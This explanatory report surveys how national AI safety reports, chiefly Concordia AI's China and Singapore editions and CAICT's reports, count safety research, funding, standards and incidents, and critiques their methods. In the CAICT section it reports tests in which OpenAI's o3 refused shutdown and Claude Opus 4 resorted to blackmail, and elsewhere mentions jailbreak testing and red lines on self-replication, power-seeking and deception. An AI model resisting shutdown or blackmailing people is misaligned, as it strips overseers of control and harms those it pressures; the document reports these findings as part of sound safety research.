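# How countries' AI safety research, funding, standards and incidents are surveyed and reported

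## What a national AI safety report measures

A national AI safety report surveys what one country does to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It covers who in the country researches AI safety, who funds it, which technical standards are being prepared and what has already gone wrong. AI safety here means work to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control involving AI systems. Authors define AI safety somewhat differently, so two reports can disagree about a country without either containing an error.

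### Who writes the reports

The oldest series appears to be the one on China, published by Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who works at Concordia, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a social enterprise based in Beijing. The first edition, of about 160 pages, came out in October 2023, shortly before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Concordia's chief executive shared it with others. In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) reported that it had since briefed more than a dozen organisations on the findings, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute.

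Governments also publish reports, usually through a national AI safety institute (AISI). An AISI is a government-backed body that tests AI models, or develops methods and standards for testing them, whatever its official name. Singapore's designated AISI is the Digital Trust Centre. It hosts *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and has worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents can complete routine office tasks without leaking data. In February 2025, China launched what it regards as its counterpart to these institutes, under the English name China AI Safety and Development Association. The Chinese name describes a research network, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, noted that little public information about the association existed.

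State think tanks also write these reports. In November 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, released a research report whose title Jeffrey Ding translates as "AI Safety/Security" in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. University centres such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly supply publication datasets that others use to calculate national totals.

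Concordia updated its China report in May 2024. In February 2025 Japan's institute, then a year old, issued the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024*, which despite its title covers the institute's own activities. Concordia published another China edition in 2025 and a report on Singapore that July. The organisers of an *AI Governance Talk* billed the Singapore report as the first comprehensive analysis of safety work there. The Japanese institute published a new edition of its report in March 2026. On 14 July, Concordia announced its 2026 China edition, with an interactive companion website, in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*.

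### Four kinds of data

National AI safety reports can rarely measure a country's safety effort directly, so they use indicators, which are quantities that stand for part of it. The indicators cover research, funding, standards and incidents, but few reports give all four equal space. Concordia's 2024 China edition has chapters on technical research, international and domestic governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion, but none on funding or incidents.

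Research is the easiest to count because researchers publish. Reports usually count papers and preprints (papers released before peer review) per month or year. Concordia AI found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of the most capable models in the half-year to spring 2024, compared with 6 a month in the previous seven months. Such a count misses research that companies don't publish, and it gives a minor benchmark the same weight as a major result. Compilers must also decide which country the research belongs to. Concordia included a team at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in its list of key Chinese safety groups but left ByteDance off its map of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States had done the work.

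Money is harder to trace. The usual indicators are the budget of the national institute and the total of public grants for safety projects. Both omit what companies spend in-house and the salaries of university staff whose research time no grant pays for. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, acknowledged in 2021 that no comprehensive method existed for comparing even general AI research funding across countries. Analysts had relied on papers and patents instead, assuming that output follows spending. That assumption fails wherever the same sum buys more papers in one country than in another, so a funding table built on it may only measure publications.

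A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out agreed requirements or methods. Compliance is usually voluntary unless a law refers to the standard. The simplest indicator is the number of standards that a country's bodies have published or are preparing, though this doesn't measure whether companies follow them. The published and in-preparation counts can differ widely. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (Concordia AI, 2026) describes a Chinese report that proposed eight new standards for AI agents and gave six of them priority for the next one to two years. A survey that counts only adopted standards would omit all eight until the committees finish them.

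Standards are also hard to assign to a single country. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a non-governmental organisation under the United Nations framework, released two standards on security testing for generative AI and large language models. According to Concordia AI, staff of Ant Group, a Chinese payments company, wrote most of the language model standard. But the writers and reviewers of the two standards also included people from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a tally by country could plausibly credit China, the United States, both or neither.

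An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Reports usually count the entries in an incident database, and this count has wider gaps than the other indicators. Nobody can enter an event that the victim never noticed or the company never disclosed. A country with a large English-language press tends to have more recorded incidents than a country without one, even if AI systems fail equally often in both. And if a chatbot from a firm in one country gives dangerous medical advice to a user in another, the compiler must decide whether to count the incident under the developer's country or the user's.

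### Ways of collecting the data

The reports' policy content comes mostly from document review, in which researchers read laws, official plans, speeches and company disclosures and summarise the parts relevant to safety. Readers can check the summaries against the originals, but a summary can mislead if it gives every document the same standing. For example, Concordia's 2024 edition covered drafts of a national AI law that included special oversight of foundation models (large models that serve as the base for many applications). Concordia noted that the drafts came from experts and had no official status, which a bare list of provisions would not show.

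To count publications, the compiler chooses a source of papers, selects the relevant ones by search terms or by hand, and assigns each to a country based on its authors' employers. If a paper has authors in two countries, the compiler can give each country full credit or a share, and this choice alone can change the totals. Search terms also introduce errors, since a search for "robustness" will also return papers on bridge design, and a search for "safety" may miss a paper on making a model forget how to synthesise a toxin.

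Questionnaires can collect information that nobody publishes, such as the size of a firm's testing team. The British government has used them to survey companies that test and audit AI systems. The results depend on who answers, and firms with something to show have more reason to reply. Two respondents may also tick the same box but mean different things by "safety". In an interview, the interviewer can ask what the respondent means, and the respondent can explain why a ministry dropped a programme or a laboratory changed direction. However, interviews rarely produce numbers, and outsiders cannot repeat them when the interviewees are anonymous.

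Budget analysis starts from government accounts and grant databases, which seldom label projects as AI. *Measuring the AI content of government‑funded R&D projects* (OECD, 2021) therefore identifies AI projects by searching for key terms in project descriptions from 13 funding databases, which cover eight member countries and the European Union. A newer top-down method, which the OECD developed with the European Commission, multiplies broad national investment figures by an estimate of AI's share, based on patents and education statistics. The key-term method is more promising for safety because an analyst could substitute a list of safety terms. The top-down method would need an estimate of safety's share within AI, and patents are a poor guide to that share because safety work often isn't meant to produce a product.

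Most incident data comes from media monitoring. People or software scan the news for AI failures, merge stories about the same event and record what happened. The method is fast and covers many countries, but the figures may change only because editors' interests have changed.

### Safety, security and frontier AI

Every method above requires deciding what counts as AI safety, and the neighbouring terms overlap. AI security is the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, theft and tampering. AI ethics and "responsible AI" are looser labels that commonly cover fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability, and many authors treat safety as one part of them.

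In 2024, Concordia AI counted protection against accidents and misuse as safety, and excluded the cybersecurity of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), data security and the physical protection of computing sites. It also excluded autonomous weapons, to keep to civilian risks. It included two topics that many people would call security: the use of advanced AI to mount cyberattacks or develop biological and chemical weapons, and the ability of advanced models to withstand inputs designed to fool them.

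The line between safety and security is harder to draw in Chinese, because the term 人工智能安全 covers both. Concordia translates it as "AI safety/security" where the context does not settle the meaning. Official Chinese lists often mix the two. The 2026 priorities of TC260, the Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity, include agent safety, guardrails, data security and the protection of personal information, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety and security are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies", because the Communist Party's political goals remain central to it. Concordia's 2024 findings give that argument some support, since safety projects at several influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security, and much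 less with the risks of the most advanced models. A count of Chinese activity under the official term will therefore include work that readers in London or Washington might not regard as safety.

Some reports narrow their scope further to frontier AI, which usually means the most capable general-purpose models. Concordia also includes narrow models with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering. Its 2024 scheme counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier AI, but not GPT-3 or the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The frontier moves as models improve, so a report that keeps its definition but updates its examples will count different things from year to year.

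An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose two countries, A and B, produce ten papers between them. The narrow definition counts only work on the safety of frontier AI, while the broad one counts work on the safety, security or ethics of any kind of AI.

| Invented paper | Country | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Removing knowledge of toxins from a large language model | A | yes | yes |
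| 2. Testing whether a large model deceives its users | A | yes | yes |
| 3. Prompts that defeat a leading chatbot's safeguards | A | yes | yes |
| 4. Stickers that make a small vision model misread road signs | A | no | yes |
| 5. Explaining the errors of a small medical-image classifier | B | no | yes |
| 6. Protecting model weights from theft | B | no | yes |
| 7. Keeping patient records private during training | B | no | yes |
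| 8. Gender bias in a hiring model | B | no | yes |
| 9. A comparison of companies' AI ethics codes | B | no | yes |
| 10. Faster training for image generators | A | no | no |
| **Total** | | **3** | **9** |

Under the narrow definition, three of the ten papers are about safety, all from country A. Under the broad one, nine are, and B leads by five to four. The Chinese term covers safety and security but not ethics, so a compiler who followed it would count the first seven papers and put A ahead again, by four to three.

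### Official research statistics

For most sciences, an agreed classification limits this kind of disagreement. The OECD has supplied the standard definition of research and development (R&D) for more than half a century, and its *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) contains the current table of fields. To qualify as R&D, an activity must be novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Statisticians then sort R&D spending and staff by subject using the OECD's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* (2015), which has six broad fields and 42 sub-fields.

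Neither AI nor AI safety is among the 42 sub-fields. Computing has one, "computer and information sciences". Notes to the 2007 version, *The Revised Field of Science and Technology Classification*, place hardware development under electrical engineering and the social side of computing under media and communications. A country's AI safety research would therefore be spread across several sub-fields. A study of chatbot safeguards would fall under computer science, along with bioinformatics, a study of liability for AI accidents under law, and a study of machine ethics under philosophy. Once a statistics office has added up each sub-field, nobody can separate the safety projects from the totals.

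The OECD added biotechnology and nanotechnology to the classification in 2006, and it allows for new sub-fields as new areas of knowledge emerge. The OECD's *Annexes to the Frascati Manual* explain that before this revision, statisticians who wanted figures for biotechnology, health or information technology had to combine data from several classifications or write new survey questions. People who compile AI safety reports are in that position now. A single statistics office could add a safety question to its survey of companies, but the OECD's guidance on such surveys, *Implementing the OECD Frascati Manual*, is voluntary, and one country's figures could not be compared with any others. So report compilers make their own counts, each with its own sources, search terms and rules for what to include.

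A new sub-field would also miss some safety work, because not all of it is R&D. The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D, even when research staff carry them out, along with routine compliance checks and the enforcement of standards. For example, an ordinary blood test is not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests on patients taking a new drug is. In software, inventing a new security technique counts as R&D, but using standard methods of security verification does not. By the same logic, an institute does R&D when it devises a new way to detect deception in a model, but most of the hours its staff then spend running the finished test on other models would not be counted.

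## Concordia AI's reports on China and Singapore

No statistics office separates AI safety from the rest of computing, so Concordia AI built a dataset of Chinese safety papers and has kept adding to it. *State of AI Safety in China* takes its research figures from this dataset, and outsiders now quote them when comparing China with the West. Most of the report's other content comes from document review.

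### The editions

Concordia AI, then called Concordia Consulting, released the first edition on 23 October 2023, according to its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. In the executive summary, reproduced in a forum post titled *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023), Concordia argued that people abroad understood little of what China thought and did about AI safety, and it presented the report as a way to close that gap. Because it was writing for a foreign audience, Concordia gave the second edition the same focus as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, risks from the most advanced models, and then looked for Chinese material that fitted.

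Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse wrote the second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, which came out on 14 May 2024 as 107 slides. They said they updated the report after less than seven months because of good feedback and the speed of AI development. At the start of 2025, Concordia AI published a shorter review of the previous year, which covered the same subjects as the 2024 edition's chapters, except for public opinion. It published another full edition later in 2025.

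The newest edition came out on 14 July 2026 and was soon out of date. Three days later, Concordia AI told its subscribers that President Xi Jinping would attend the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering, for the first time. By late September, the standards committee TC260 had a new version of its AI safety framework. Concordia covers such news in its newsletter about every two weeks, so readers who want the current picture need both the report and the newsletter.

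### Papers per month

The 2026 edition's companion website displays the paper database, whose latest figures are much higher than the earlier ones. Chinese researchers were producing 50 to 60 safety papers a month by mid-2026, according to *Nathan Goes to China*, a dispatch by the American podcaster Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution.

| Period | Papers a month | Concordia published the figure in |
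|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | May 2024 |
| November 2023 to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | May 2024 |
| 2023, average | about 7 | early 2025 |
| 2024, average | 18 | early 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | 2026 (website) |

In early 2025 Concordia noted that the monthly count had held steady through 2024 and suggested that interest might have levelled off, but the count has roughly tripled since then.

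Labenz describes the whole rise as more than tenfold, from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Concordia's own figure for 2023 was six or seven a month, which makes the rise roughly seven- to tenfold. Labenz, a well-informed visitor, also guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China has caught up. At the low end it has, while at the high end it produces only a fraction as many papers. Concordia's figures can't narrow the range because they cover only China.

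### How a paper enters the dataset

Concordia set out its rules most fully in the 2024 edition. Its staff first collected preprints and published papers to which Chinese authors had made a "substantial contribution", starting from April 2023. The word "substantial" leaves room for judgement, and many safety papers have authors in several countries. For example, the 2024 edition highlights a paper on the dangers of using language models as agents in scientific research. It came from an international team that included a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so a survey of another country's research could also count it.

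Concordia then kept only papers that studied frontier models, by which it meant mainly large models and AI models for scientific research. This excluded a paper on a small image classifier, for example, however relevant it was to safety. Concordia acknowledged that the rule left out many safety-relevant papers, but it wanted a clearly defined dataset in which it could have high confidence. This is a fair reason, because whether a paper studies a large language model is easy to check, while the safety relevance of a paper on small classifiers is often a matter of opinion.

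The filter most affects interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a model, because researchers often work on small models that they can analyze completely. Concordia reported in 2024 that Chinese interpretability research on frontier models was scarce, partly because researchers used smaller models. The scarcity may therefore reflect the filter rather than a neglect of interpretability by Chinese researchers. Comparing countries on this point would require applying the same filter to both.

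Concordia then sorted the remaining papers by research direction, using categories adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks:

- Alignment covers attempts to control what a model tends to do. Teams at ByteDance and Fudan University, for example, worked on unlearning, which removes selected knowledge from a trained model.
- Robustness is resistance to attack and disturbance. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI tested whether doctored images could mislead Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V.
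- Systemic safety deals with wider dangers such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a benchmark for misuse in chemistry.
- Monitoring includes interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and smaller topics such as hidden triggers planted in a model. Tianjin University's OpenEval, for instance, tests language models for signs of power-seeking and self-awareness.

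Alignment was the largest category in spring 2024. Alignment and robustness still dominated at the end of the year, though interpretability had grown in both number of papers and share of the total. Concordia also counted 17 papers in 2024 with "agent" in the title and expected more.

The American categories make the Chinese work easier for Western readers to understand, but they hide some differences. Concordia lists FLAMES, a benchmark from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, under value alignment. FLAMES tests models against the usual standards of harmlessness and also against Chinese values such as harmony. An American benchmark on value alignment would probably be in the same category but measure something rather different.

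Some of the rise from 6 papers a month to 50 or 60 probably comes from researchers switching to large language models, which took over much of AI research between 2023 and 2026. A robustness group that once attacked image classifiers could move to attacking chatbots without doing any more safety work than before. Its papers would have failed Concordia's filter in 2023 and would pass it now. The published averages also aren't given as a share of all Chinese AI research. If that research grew severalfold in the same period, safety's share of it grew much less than the count suggests, and possibly not at all. The rise is still too large to dismiss, but the count covers only safety papers about large models, not all safety research.

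### The anchor-author rule

To identify important research groups, Concordia recorded the last two or three authors, sometimes known as anchor authors, for every paper in the dataset. In computer science, the person who did most of the work is usually listed first and the senior researchers last, so Concordia assumed that the last authors had probably guided the research. A group qualified as a "Key Chinese AI Safety-relevant Research Group" if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on at least three papers.

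Suppose a professor in group P is the last author of three papers on chatbot safeguards, so group P qualifies. In group Q, three professors are each the last author of two such papers. Group Q has twice the output but doesn't qualify, because none of the three reaches the threshold. The rule therefore favours groups with one dominant figure. One practical advantage is that a student can't put a laboratory on the list by being a middle author on many papers. The rule works less well for papers that list authors alphabetically, as is common in mathematics and some theoretical work, because the last position then doesn't indicate seniority.

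Concordia listed 13 key groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, although the number of papers had more than doubled. It removed five groups because they had published too little relevant work since 2023, and merged two Tsinghua groups because Huang Minlie had led all the relevant work at both. It added four groups: ByteDance's Responsible AI team, the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab at Peking University, the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and Tsinghua's Natural Language Processing Lab.

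Concordia said the list had shrunk because the bar for inclusion was much higher, with a new requirement of three frontier safety papers in about a year. It also said its data showed more groups taking an interest in safety. The explanation for the shorter list is sound, since a group could drop off without doing less than before, and the merger removed one entry but no researchers. But the two lists can't show that interest rose, because that would require applying the same rule to both dates.

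Under Concordia's three-paper rule, the number of groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December, and the number of private company laboratories among them rose from two to five. Because the monthly output of papers had held steady, Concordia suggested that more researchers might be making frontier safety their main subject.

The number of groups may also have doubled because the dataset grew. Concordia's monthly averages imply that the dataset held about 130 papers in May 2024 and about 270 in mid-December, so the number of papers doubled too. A laboratory that publishes one safety paper every six months has two after a year and three after a year and a half, so it crosses the threshold without publishing any faster. If Concordia counted only papers from the previous twelve months each time, its interpretation is plausible. If it counted everything since April 2023, much of the doubling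 would have happened anyway.

The rule also doesn't specify which groups count as Chinese. The 2024 list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States. Concordia seems to have counted groups that either were located in China or had a Chinese owner. Each criterion is defensible, but counting one country's groups by both and another's by location alone would favor the first country.

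By 2026 Shanghai AI Laboratory stood out, accounting for roughly one in ten papers in the database, according to ChinaTalk's October 2026 article *China's AI Safety Money Problem*. It has a dedicated safety programme but also builds the InternLM models, and ChinaTalk notes that none of China's largest institutions in the field works mainly on safety. A laboratory can publish many safety papers while devoting only a small share of its staff and computing power to safety.

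### Research honours as a measure of quality

Counting papers does not distinguish good research from bad. Concordia tried to correct for this in the 2024 edition by looking up the anchor authors' past honours, since grading well over a hundred papers would have taken a panel of experts. It used self-reported best-paper awards or nominations at nine leading machine-learning conferences, and inclusion in a Stanford index of the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in each field.

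Six of the 11 groups had an anchor author with an award or nomination, and seven had one in the Stanford index. Eight groups had at least one of the two honours, so five had both. Concordia concluded from this that the groups' future safety research was likely to be high quality.

The data only weakly support that conclusion. The Stanford index covers citations up to the end of 2022, and the dataset of safety papers begins in April 2023, so the index can't include citations to those papers. The professors earned their citations for other work, much of it presumably in ordinary language processing or computer vision. The honours belong to individuals, but one decorated professor is enough to credit a whole group, including the students who wrote the papers. Citation indices also favour people with long careers, so a young group with an original idea about deception in language models would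 score nothing.

Concordia conceded that the measures were incomplete and lagged behind current work, but defended them as standard in the field and told readers to judge the papers for themselves. The honours show only that by 2024 established Chinese scientists, as well as newcomers, were putting their names to safety papers. Some direct evidence of quality came from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put ByteDance's unlearning paper on its list of the best machine-learning safety papers of 2023.

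### Law and diplomacy

Concordia divides the domestic governance chapter into layers, which helps readers distinguish leaders' speeches from laws. The layers are national guidance from the leadership, national regulations, ethics reviews of scientific research, voluntary standards and local policies. Ng explained in an October 2024 talk that they range from hard measures, such as binding regulations, to soft ones.

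Concordia's May 2024 report found little national activity on frontier AI safety. The government's annual work report had promoted AI applications without mentioning large models, national leaders showed no apparent focus on frontier safety, and no new binding rules on frontier AI had appeared for six months. Most activity was local. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong had all issued policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, mainly to speed up development, with some provisions on safety testing or alignment. Concordia gave these policies more space than their legal weight justified because China often tests measures locally before adopting them nationally.

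In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee, at a meeting that sets domestic goals roughly every five years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI". Concordia drew attention to the word "safety" in the official English text, since some earlier official translations had used "security". The Chinese term covers both, so the translator's choice is weak evidence of what the Party meant. Concordia had better evidence in the fact that the document grouped AI with biological security and natural disasters as well as cybersecurity.

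The chapter also reports that companies had registered 302 generative AI systems by the end of 2024 under the 2023 rules for chatbots and image generators. Regulators get access to each model before its release, and both provincial and national authorities must approve it. But the tests mainly concern political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a chatbot could pass them all and still help someone make a toxin. The number of registered systems is therefore only a partial measure of safety.

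Concordia wrote at the end of 2024 that China had no national AI safety institute, though the city governments of Beijing and Shanghai had set up similar bodies and Chinese institutions had carried out more than 40 safety evaluations. A national network followed in February 2025, but ChinaTalk describes it as made up of people who already worked at Tsinghua and other institutions, with no budget or staff of its own.

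The international chapter relies on a count only once, for dialogues between China and Western countries outside formal diplomacy, including those in which officials take part unofficially. Concordia's database of these dialogues lists eight since 2022 that concentrated on AI, two of them mainly on frontier safety and governance. There were more than 40 dialogues on all subjects between China and the United States alone. Most participants were experts in foreign policy or the military, with few scientists or people from industry. The low count of AI dialogues is informative because generous selection would tend to raise it.

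Concordia relied on texts and meetings to cover official diplomacy. In 2023 China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the British summit. In November 2024, a year after the Chinese and US presidents announced a dialogue on AI, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Concordia rightly treated that agreement as a concrete result, although it concerns military AI, which barely falls within the scope of a series intended to cover civilian risks.

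### Companies, experts and the public

Concordia found company practice the hardest area to assess, and in 2024 it called internal ethics and governance work "largely a black box". It reported a senior Ant Group executive's claim that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff on the company's large models worked on ethics. Concordia noted that outsiders could not verify the figure, though Ant's leading role in writing an international testing standard gave the claim some support. Three developers, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, had described training new models to follow human intentions and avoid harmful content, but had not reported tests for more extreme dangers.

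For its review of 2024, Concordia switched to examining companies' public commitments and their leaders' statements, because the companies disclosed so little about their internal work. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. A chapter based on commitments will tend to look more encouraging than one based on practice, because it is easier to promise a test than to run one.

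The American research firm SemiAnalysis has since reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine had one at or before launch. Companies may have tested more models in private, the count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This agrees with what Concordia saw in 2024, and the 17 commitments had evidently not fixed the lack of published tests.

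Concordia has begun to fill this gap with its own tests. It runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, and in May 2026 it reported that in the first quarter of the year safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and an August update reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold. Published test scores are better evidence about a model than a company's promise, but they mean that Concordia now evaluates companies as well as reporting on them.

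Another weakness is that the chapter on experts doesn't show how many of their colleagues share their concerns. In the 2024 edition, Concordia described how influential Chinese scientists and foreign colleagues had agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including self-replication, power-seeking and deception. It also found new support for reserving a minimum share of AI budgets or staff for safety, with the investor Kai-Fu Lee and others naming figures between 10 and 20 per cent. In the review of 2024, Concordia explained that it concentrated on experts who had voiced concern about frontier risks because it lacked data and space, and acknowledged that others disagreed. The chapter therefore shows that some prominent people are worried, but a reader who takes it as a survey of Chinese opinion will overestimate the concern.

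Concordia did add one count that avoids this problem. It worked out how many sessions at three large government-backed technology conferences dealt with AI safety or governance:

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World AI Conference | 10 of 133 | 15 of 107 |
| World Internet Conference (AI sessions only) | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Zhongguancun Forum (AI sessions only) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

At the World AI Conference the share nearly doubled, from 7.5 to 14 per cent. The other two conferences had too few AI sessions to show a trend. Concordia itself hosted a forum on frontier AI safety and governance at the 2024 World AI Conference, one of the conferences it surveyed.

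The 2024 edition included only one new poll on public opinion, from The Paper, a state-backed news outlet. In it, 63 per cent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. More than two-thirds of respondents were under 35, and the poll's meaning of "loss of control" was unclear. Concordia warned that none of the available polls had a fully representative sample and marked its own conclusions with an asterisk.

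### Singapore

In July 2025 Concordia published *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, about a country that builds few frontier models. According to *AI Governance Talk*'s summary, the report's central claim is that small states with limited resources can still help shape emerging AI safety norms, even though the global debate concentrates on the few countries that develop the largest models.

Singapore is a good case for the claim because it has done several things that don't require a frontier model, such as bringing people together. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) aims to identify the areas of technical safety research that experts broadly agree are valuable. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to *Strengthening global AI Safety*,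 an article written from the host's point of view, more than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed.

Another is testing in languages that the large developers tend to neglect. Singapore, whose safety institute is the Digital Trust Centre, co-leads the testing work of the international network of such institutes. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes a joint exercise in ten languages, including Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The testers looked at violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). Most training and testing is in English, so a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. A small multilingual country can help find such failures without training a large model of its own.

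Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that her region is keen to adopt AI but is only starting to recognise the extent of the risks. That suggests a third role for Singapore, as a go-between that turns research from elsewhere into tools its neighbours can use.

A conference with participants from 11 countries shows that Singapore can convene experts, but it is harder to say whether these activities shape norms. Stronger evidence would be a funding agency elsewhere changing its priorities because of the Consensus, or a developer fixing a safeguard because of the joint tests. Singapore's influence is plausible, and the second edition of the Consensus in 2026 suggests that the experts found the first worth repeating, but lists of events and documents can't confirm that influence.

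The China template suits Singapore only in part. The chapters on domestic and international governance work for any country, but the technical chapter works less well for a small one. If a small country had four groups that met the three-paper rule, and one group's professor took a job abroad, its list would shrink by a quarter. The rule would also miss much of Singapore's work. A research agenda with a hundred contributors would count as one paper at most, credited only to the last author listed, and joint testing might produce no paper at all.

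The chapter on industry would also need a different subject. In the China report, it covers how developers make their own models safe. In a country where few companies build frontier models, a chapter on how banks, hospitals and ministries check the models they buy would be more useful.

Singapore's history is another reason that Concordia's restriction to frontier AI fits the country less well. RVO (2026), the Dutch government's enterprise agency, noted in a study of Singapore's AI research and industry that the country published both its first national AI strategy and its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, before any of the models that Concordia classes as frontier AI existed. A survey that starts from frontier models would treat the origins of Singapore's approach as background. RVO wrote for European organisations seeking partners and focused mainly on the research environment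 and applied AI. Its report overlaps with Concordia's on governance, but neither could replace the other.

### Concordia's part in the field

Concordia also takes part in the work it describes. In the 2024 edition, it named one committee of the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed association, as the alliance's most active on frontier safety. At the back of the same edition, Concordia mentions that it serves as deputy chief expert of the alliance's AI safety governance committee, apparently the same one. It has also organised a fellowship on AI safety in China and advised on policy. The Cognitive Revolution noted in 2025 that Concordia had written a risk management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, which produced a tenth of the papers in Concordia's database.

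The pattern repeats in Singapore. In December 2024, seven months before the report came out, Concordia AI hosted a closed workshop on safety testing there with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing. Jonathan Lee of Concordia presented the findings at Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore* event. The panellists were Concordia's chief executive, an official from the country's digital regulator, and a director of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, all of whom worked for organisations with a stake in how Singapore's record looked.

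Concordia discloses much of this. It said in the 2024 edition's conflict-of-interest statement that no government or political group funded it or was affiliated with it, but that it had received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It said the fees were unrelated to the report, and argued that its activity in the field put it in a unique position to understand the field. That argument has some merit, because an outsider would have struggled to learn which of an industry association's many committees work on frontier safety.

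Concordia also has an interest in showing that China takes AI safety seriously, because its stated aims include international cooperation on the subject, which is easier to argue for if China does. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, interviewed Ng and Tse shortly before the 2024 edition appeared, for a podcast also called *The State of AI Safety in China*. In its introduction, the council claims that Chinese safety work is more advanced than outsiders appreciate and concludes directly from this that international coordination is "quite possible".

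The most likely effect is on emphasis, since nothing suggests that Concordia invents or conceals findings. The 2024 edition includes much that doesn't suit an optimistic message: leaders who say little about frontier safety, companies whose claims nobody can check, and a standard that mentions deception and self-replication but requires no measures against them. Emphasis is harder to check, because readers can't easily tell which speeches Concordia read and left out, or how many scientists at the same conferences dismissed the risks.

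The paper count is easier to check, because Concordia publishes the list of papers and a guide to its rules. Two outside researchers could apply the rules separately to a hundred candidate papers and see how often they agree with each other and with Concordia. The expert chapter could be checked similarly if Concordia fixed a list of scientists in advance, say the heads of the fifty largest AI laboratories, and reported what each had said about the risks, or that they had said nothing.

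## How Chinese official bodies report on AI safety

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research body, reports on China's AI safety work, as does Concordia, which is outside the government. CAICT also helps write standards and manages the AI Industry Alliance of China. It has evaluated AI models since 2018, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) recommended it to foreign safety institutes as a partner on evaluations.

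### CAICT's reports

CAICT published two overlapping reports on AI safety/security, in November 2025 and January 2026. The first, a 58-page research report, ranks risks and gives test results for coding models. The second, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report"), advises companies on managing the risks.

CAICT holds the copyright to the January report and mentions no outside client. The report's four authors have ties to CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. The report therefore probably reflects official thinking, though it isn't a statement of government policy.

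CAICT compiled it by reviewing laws and policies in China, the European Union, the United States, Britain and Singapore, reusing its own earlier frameworks, and collecting examples from banking, medicine, transport, energy and telecoms. It thanks Tencent, Alibaba, China Mobile and the Postal Savings Bank of China for their help, and also presents all four as examples of good practice. CAICT writes that the bank's filters greatly reduced the risk of improper chatbot output, but gives no figure.

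The report's examples of models defying their operators come mostly from American companies. OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, for instance, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs of one experiment. American developers and their outside testers publish many such results, so the examples are little evidence that Chinese models behave better.

The November report ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the result:

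| Priority | Reasoning | CAICT's example |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe, likely and already visible in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Less severe, but likely and from mature technology | Chatbots that leak data in certain industries |
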